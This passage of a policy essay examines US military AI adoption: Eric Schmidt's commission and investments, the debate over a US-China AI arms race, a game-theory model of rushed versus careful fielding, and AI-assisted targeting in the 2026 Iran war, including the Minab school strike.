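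Schmidt's statement also called Project Maven the Pentagon's most successful effort to deliver AI so far. He was then on the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose employees were protesting the project. According to Defense One's *Eric Schmidt Didn’t Know That Google Was Working the Pentagon's AI Project* (2018), he said he had learned of Google's part in it from the press because the company had deliberately kept him out of its dealings with the Pentagon.

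By 2021 Schmidt was more alarmed about China. In *Emerging Technologies and Defense*, his testimony to the Senate, he called Chinese leadership in key technologies "a national crisis" (Schmidt, 2021). He said that much of what the military needed was already on sale and that the military should "buy more of it". He also wanted the Pentagon to design missiles the way carmakers design cars, with simulations and quick revisions. Three years earlier he had called hardware "simply the delivery system for the software". Lynch later moved in the same direction, from software to a fund that backs missile makers.

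The commission closed on 1 October 2021. Four days later Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit he funds, to continue the commission's work. More than a dozen of the commission's staff joined him, CNBC reported, and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, became the new group's chief executive. In June 2025 the project held an AI exhibition in Washington, which Goldman (2025) covered for Fortune in *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it*.

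Schmidt's view of the problem hardly changed in this period. At a 2023 event, recorded in FDD's *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC*, he said the government was "really bad at buying and doing software" and could not bring in a small team to fix things. DDS still existed at the time and was supposed to be that kind of team.

### Building the best AI and using the AI that exists

In March 2025 Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper warns that it would be dangerous for the United States to race to create superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) through a crash programme like the Manhattan Project.

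If the United States gathered its best researchers and chips for such a project, success could leave China at America's mercy, and losing control of what they built could harm China along with everyone else. China's leaders would therefore have a reason to stop the project either way, first by spying and hacking and, at worst, by attacking the data centres. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and wanted both governments to recognise it and keep it stable.

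This does not contradict Lynch, who wants the military to put existing AI to use. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also favoured that, and were warning about a race to build the most capable AI. A country can succeed at one without the other. A drone unit can benefit from a two-year-old image-recognition model if it uses the model well. Even the best model in the world is useless to a unit that has no computer to run it on.

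The NSCAI wanted the United States to win both races, so its report supports Lynch on adoption but also contains much that he has not argued for. In practice, the races are hard to separate. Both use the same chips and data centres, so a Chinese analyst may not be able to tell which race a new American data centre is for.

Schmidt's advice changed more than his assumptions did. In 2021 he told senators that if China took the lead, the advantages of being first would make it hard to catch. In 2025 he described the danger that whoever is second in the race to superintelligence would sabotage the leader, and they have a strong reason to do so if being first is worth that much.

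### Schmidt's stake in Lynch's company

Schmidt's agreement with Lynch is weaker evidence because Schmidt has money in Lynch's company, Rebellion. His venture capital firm invested in it in 2019, a month after he left Alphabet, according to Guyer. *Eric Schmidt's Hidden Influence Over US Defense Spending*, a watchdog report from the Tech Transparency Project, describes the investment as his own. He sat on Rebellion's board while he chaired the commission and, until 2020, the Defense Innovation Board. Rebellion's website linked his photograph to his profile at the Defense Innovation Board, which was advising the Pentagon on the kind of technology Rebellion sold.

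In 2020 Rebellion also funded a CSIS study that urged more use of machine learning in gathering and analysing intelligence, which was part of Rebellion's business. CSIS told Guyer that it stood behind its scholars' independence.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit advocacy group, objected to Schmidt's position and the commission's secrecy. Its lawyer John Davisson told Guyer that Schmidt had "many, many financial incentives" to want agencies to adopt AI aggressively. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) recounts that EPIC sued and a court ordered the commission to open its meetings and records. But the government withheld all 38 pages of Schmidt's financial disclosure. Most other commissioners had filed between seven and 11 pages. CNBC later counted more than 50 investments in AI companies that Schmidt and entities connected to him made while he was chairman.

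Work replied that commissioners watched for conflicts and kept their discussions away from "particular commercial interests". CNBC found no sign that Schmidt had broken any rule. People close to him said he had disclosed his investments in a confidential filing, and Congress had meant the commission to include people from the industry. Walter Shaub, a former head of the US Office of Government Ethics, accepted that the investments were technically legal but called them "absolutely a conflict of interest". He said Schmidt could have published his disclosure or stopped investing in AI while he was chairman.

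These replies deal with favours to a single company, which nobody has shown. They don't address the broader problem that someone who owns parts of dozens of AI companies gains when the government buys more AI from anyone. The commission could hardly avoid the subject of government AI purchases. Schmidt was also not the only member with such an interest. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which now share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, all had executives on the commission, which recommended more cloud computing.

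Rebellion was probably a small part of Schmidt's financial interests. If he had owned a tenth of the company at its $1.15 billion valuation, his stake would have been worth $115 million, or about 0.6% of the $20 billion fortune that CNBC attributed to him. He still held millions of Alphabet shares, according to the Tech Transparency Project.

A financial interest makes a person's word weaker evidence for a claim, but it does not make the claim false. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the Pentagon needs to adopt AI faster. If an independent expert would say so 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is not, hearing it from that expert should raise your estimate to 75%. If an investor who stands to profit would say so 90% of the time in either case, hearing it from the investor should leave your estimate at 50%, not lower it.

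Schmidt is presumably somewhere between the two, and his credibility varies by subject. An investor could be expected to call for buying more commercial technology, as he does, so that recommendation needs support from people with less at stake. His investments explain the commission's demands for tougher testing much less well, since such testing would slow sales.

Lynch and Schmidt are also not fully independent sources. Schmidt praised Lynch's team, invested in his company, Rebellion, and sat on its board, and the commission's staff consulted DDS. They may agree because both saw the same problems inside the Pentagon, but they had also been listening to each other, and from 2019 both stood to gain if Rebellion did well.

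## Is there an AI arms race, and would faster adoption help win it?

Lynch and Schmidt both rely on three claims that people often treat as one: that the United States and China are in an AI arms race, that China is putting AI into regular military use faster, and that the United States would be safer if it moved faster. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, China could be moving faster, and the United States could still make itself less safe by fielding systems that fail.

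### The case for urgency

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven and then the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, put the argument carefully when he spoke to Steve Blank's Stanford class in 2020. In Blank's paraphrase, Shanahan imagined the United States and China close to war twenty years later. He said that using AI throughout its force would not guarantee an American victory, but that if China had such a force and the United States did not, the risk of defeat would be unacceptably high.

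This is an argument for faster adoption as insurance, so it can hold even if China is not ahead today. But it depends on AI mattering a great deal in battle, which no war between major powers has tested.

Shanahan also thought that speed made AI more reliable. When Maven's software reached Afghanistan, it could not recognise women in full-length burkas, because its developers had not trained it on such images. The first updates took four or five months, but later ones sometimes took about two weeks. If flaws like this appear only in the field, a long approval process at headquarters will not find them, and slow updates leave soldiers using flawed software for longer.

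Radha Plumb ran the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in the last year of the Biden administration. In April 2025 she warned that the United States could lose its technological superiority to China, according to Defense One's *‘All hands on deck' moment in the US-China AI race*. She concluded from Ukraine's cheap drones that the Pentagon needs a much faster cycle from a soldier's need to a technology, then to a realistic test, and back again. She also opposed leaving AI "entirely unregulated".

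Both had led offices that existed to spread AI through the Pentagon, so they could be expected to favour doing so. But their accounts of how software fails and improves are first-hand and deserve more weight than their forecasts about China.

### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says there is no AI arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses a definition Michael Wallace published in 1979, in which rivalry makes two countries' military spending grow by more than 10% a year, when 4% to 5% is normal. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon put $5 billion into AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of its budget. For AI alone to raise a $700 billion budget by 10%, AI spending would have had to grow by $70 billion in a year, 14 times the estimated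 $5 billion.

Scharre still held this view in October 2025, when he told Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI's share was about 1% and said, "That's not even a priority."

One reply is that the AI budget has grown quickly from a small base. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. These figures are lower than Bloomberg's, and Scharre says the department has no good count. This growth does not pass Wallace's test, which concerns a country's whole military budget. But the test suits battleships better than software, because a program that lets a headquarters handle twice as many targets could change a war without noticeably raising total spending.

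Heather Roff made a different objection in 2019, writing that the arms-race frame "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Scharre, who quotes her, adds that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile or a tank. Nobody can count a rival's AI the way a navy can count battleships, and a lead in translation software is little evidence of having better drones.

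CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) starts from the same comparison with electricity but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that there will be many AI arms races among many countries. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* divides the American contest with China into five races. It rates the American position as far more precarious in the race to get AI into national security organisations than in the race to build human-level AI. Roff's objection therefore makes it hard to say who is ahead "in AI", but it does not rule out a contest over, say, drones that can fly through jamming.

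Scharre himself calls the contest an "adoption competition". He puts American AI companies' lead at perhaps six to 12 months, and thinks the US military is at least five years behind the best AI available, and maybe ten. Suppose American companies are a year ahead, but the US military takes five years to adopt a model and China's military takes three. Chinese units would then be using AI a year more advanced than what American units have.

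That is close to what Lynch believes, so most of his argument holds even if Scharre is right to object to the phrase "arms race." Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), reject the idea of a race altogether. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, they argue that a lead in AI models cannot last because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had one four months later. Most of Lynch's argument holds here too, because a rival cannot copy another military's training, habits and buying rules so easily, so a lead in adoption might last longer.

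### Can talk of a race start one?

Scharre thinks the better term is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel threatened, and their responses leave everyone less safe. If the Pentagon automates more of its weapons to react in seconds, Chinese commanders may decide their officers are too slow and do the same. Neither side gains an advantage, and both have less control over how a war would spread. Robert Work, later the vice chair of Schmidt's commission, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if rivals let machines decide and the machines were faster, "even if they're bad". Stock exchanges have crashed suddenly when trading programs reacted to one another, but an exchange can halt trading, whereas nobody can halt a war that way.

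Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that a state in a security dilemma is sometimes right to arm even though its rival will respond. Taiwan may be such a case. Scharre told Rodriguez that the danger comes if China's leader, Xi Jinping, believes that technology would let him take the island and keep the United States away. American systems could help prevent a war by making him doubt this, even if China then built more of its own.

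Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race, like a real race, could encourage people to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), calling the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could be self-fulfilling, as one of his co-authors recounts in Transformer. In Arbel and Tokson's account of how that might happen, each country sees the other's investment as aggressive and invests in response, and every round gives both more evidence that the race is real.

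There is a little evidence of this. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". When it came out in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards. This is only one remark, passed on to Transformer by an American researcher, and it concerns AI policy in general more than the PLA.

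The obvious reply is that the rhetoric had a real basis. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves wrote that it reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's announcement of ambitious goals. In 2017, China published its plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, American fears of losing date from that year. The PLA would presumably want better drones even if American officials had never spoken of a race.

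Ó hÉigeartaigh's main target is also the race to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which he conceded that even the leader in that race might one day be able to lock in its advantage. Lynch's argument is about using existing AI, so the objection applies more to how he and others talk about rivals than to what he wants the Pentagon to do.

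### When does rushing pay?

A simple game shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the United States and China each choose between careful fielding, in which they finish testing an AI system before giving it to their forces, and rushed fielding, in which they don't. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better. In each cell the American result comes first, and *c* is the average loss a state suffers from failures if it rushes.

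| | China is careful | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 − *c* |
| **US rushes** | 4 − *c*, 1 | 2 − *c*, 2 − *c* |

If *c* is 0.5, rushing is always the better choice. If China is careful, the United States gets 3.5 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If China rushes, the United States gets 1.5 by rushing and 1 by being careful. China faces the same numbers, so both rush and both get 1.5, half of what they would get if both were careful. This is a simple case of the security dilemma, and better judgement by either government alone would not fix it. They would need an agreement and a way for each to check that the other was finishing its tests.

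If *c* is 1.5, a government always does better by being careful, getting 3 rather than 2.5 against a careful rival and 1 rather than 0.5 against one that rushes, so rushing is a mistake. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes the similar point about AI development generally that people may be racing even though going fast is not clearly good for them.

The better choice changes from rushing to taking care when *c* rises above 1. For example, if a state loses 10 points from a serious failure, it should rush only if it thinks the chance of one is below 10%. Much of the dispute over speed is therefore about how often rushed systems fail and how much harm those failures do.

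Shanahan fears that a state that is careful while its rival rushes runs a serious risk of defeat. Suppose that outcome is worth −5 instead of 1, and *c* is still 1.5. A state should still be careful if its rival is, but it should now rush if its rival rushes, because 0.5 is much better than −5. It is therefore stable for both states to be careful or for both to rush, and a state should rush if it sees more than about an 8% chance that its rival is rushing. Talk of a race could do real damage in this case, since it has to raise each side's estimate of that chance only slightly.

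Nobody has good figures for *c*. Scharre's most worrying example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a condition in which a rotor loses lift. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000. For AI, he cites a 2019 RAND assessment that found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". One aircraft and one assessment are not enough to estimate a failure rate, but they are a reason not to assume that *c* is small.

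The game also leaves out a point in Lynch's favour, which is that being careful does not have to mean being slow. The Pentagon put the F-35 fighter into production before its first test flight, yet the programme still took 25 years to get from the initial idea to its first operational deployment. Most of the delays that Lynch complains about are in budgeting, contracting and infrastructure, and the Pentagon could shorten those without skipping any tests. Scharre accepts that the United States should compete in military AI. He wants it to spend more on testing, tell other countries what it is doing about safety, and stop talking about an arms race.

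### Is China adopting AI faster?

In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment described China as "the most capable competitor in this field", according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. This means that China is the United States' strongest rival, but not necessarily that it is ahead. The article also says that China is deploying autonomous drones quickly, has made swarms part of its military doctrine, and can bring civilian AI companies directly into the PLA's modernisation.

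Its most specific example is that the PLA has begun using DeepSeek to modernise military healthcare. The example comes from an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Using AI in hospitals is adoption, but it is only weak evidence of whether a Chinese missile unit could find a ship faster than an American one.

China may have an advantage in hardware. According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the United States leads in AI software and commercial tools, while China leads in "physical AI", meaning AI built into machines such as robots. That could help the PLA field large numbers of drones, though its officers would still have to learn to use them well.

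The serving and former Chinese officers Scharre has talked to wanted AI, but they expected it to make mistakes and wanted humans supervising it, "above the loop" as some translations put it. They also described a strong wish for control from the top. People in Washington, by contrast, often told him that China would automate eagerly because an authoritarian government does not trust its soldiers. Officers who meet foreign experts may be unusually cautious, or may say what Beijing wants foreigners to hear. Still, a military that wants senior approval for everything will struggle to get the speed that AI offers.

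Scharre also worries that the PLA may feel it is behind and take more risks to catch up, or that an order from Xi may lead it to deploy a drone with a high failure rate. He can imagine an autonomous Chinese or American boat causing a collision in the South China Sea, though he doubts that such an accident would start a full-scale war unless leaders wanted one. He says it is "not actually clear who has an advantage" in military AI adoption.

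There is better evidence about what China wants from AI in general. Transformer reports that China's main national AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through industry and does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. Critics of the race story use this to argue that the US government has misread China. The evidence gives Lynch's opponents less support than it might seem to, because a government that cares most about putting existing AI to use is competing in the area where he thinks the Pentagon is weak.

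None of this shows that China is adopting military AI faster than the United States. Showing that would require comparing how many units in each military use AI regularly and what it does for them. The claim is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it.

### What has American speed brought?

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the AI Acceleration Strategy. He said that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins", and that the Pentagon must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson take that phrase to mean AI that does not fully match human intentions. In the game's terms, Hegseth was assuming that *c* is low.

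The strategy merged overlapping innovation offices into a smaller group, but the budget did not follow, according to The Cipher Brief. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who now works for a cybersecurity company, told it that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle was "the gap between prototype and trusted operational use". Units need clean data, clear authority to act, a way to connect AI to old systems and, as Lynch argued in 2022, software that works without a network. Ordering faster adoption does not by itself meet any of these needs. OpenAI's contract gives the Pentagon access to its models only through the cloud, and an Army project to build AI for units without a connection, announced in March, was still at an early stage.

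On 28 February, seven weeks after Hegseth signed the strategy, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Maven, by then a targeting system supplied by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but each could have received much more attention than that, since a hundred teams working in parallel would have had more than two hours per target, and planners may have chosen many targets long before.

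The figure is good evidence that the US military can now use AI on a large scale. But the Pentagon had been developing Maven since 2017, so little of this capability is due to a strategy signed in January. The number of targets also measures how much the military did, not whether it hit the right things or came closer to winning.

One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Newsweek wrote that press reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November.

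Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one.

The remedy depends on what caused the mistake. If the intelligence was out of date, officers could have made the same mistake with paper maps, and the remedy might be to update data as quickly as Lynch and Shanahan want software updated. If someone gave a warning that others ignored, the Pentagon needs people with the time and authority to stop a strike. If officers trusted the system too much, speed may have been part of the problem, because a person who must approve targets quickly has less chance to notice that a building is a school.

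The strike also shows that the game leaves out harm to anyone other than the two rivals. A government that looked only at its own losses could count a failure like this as almost no loss, and would then rush far more often than it should.
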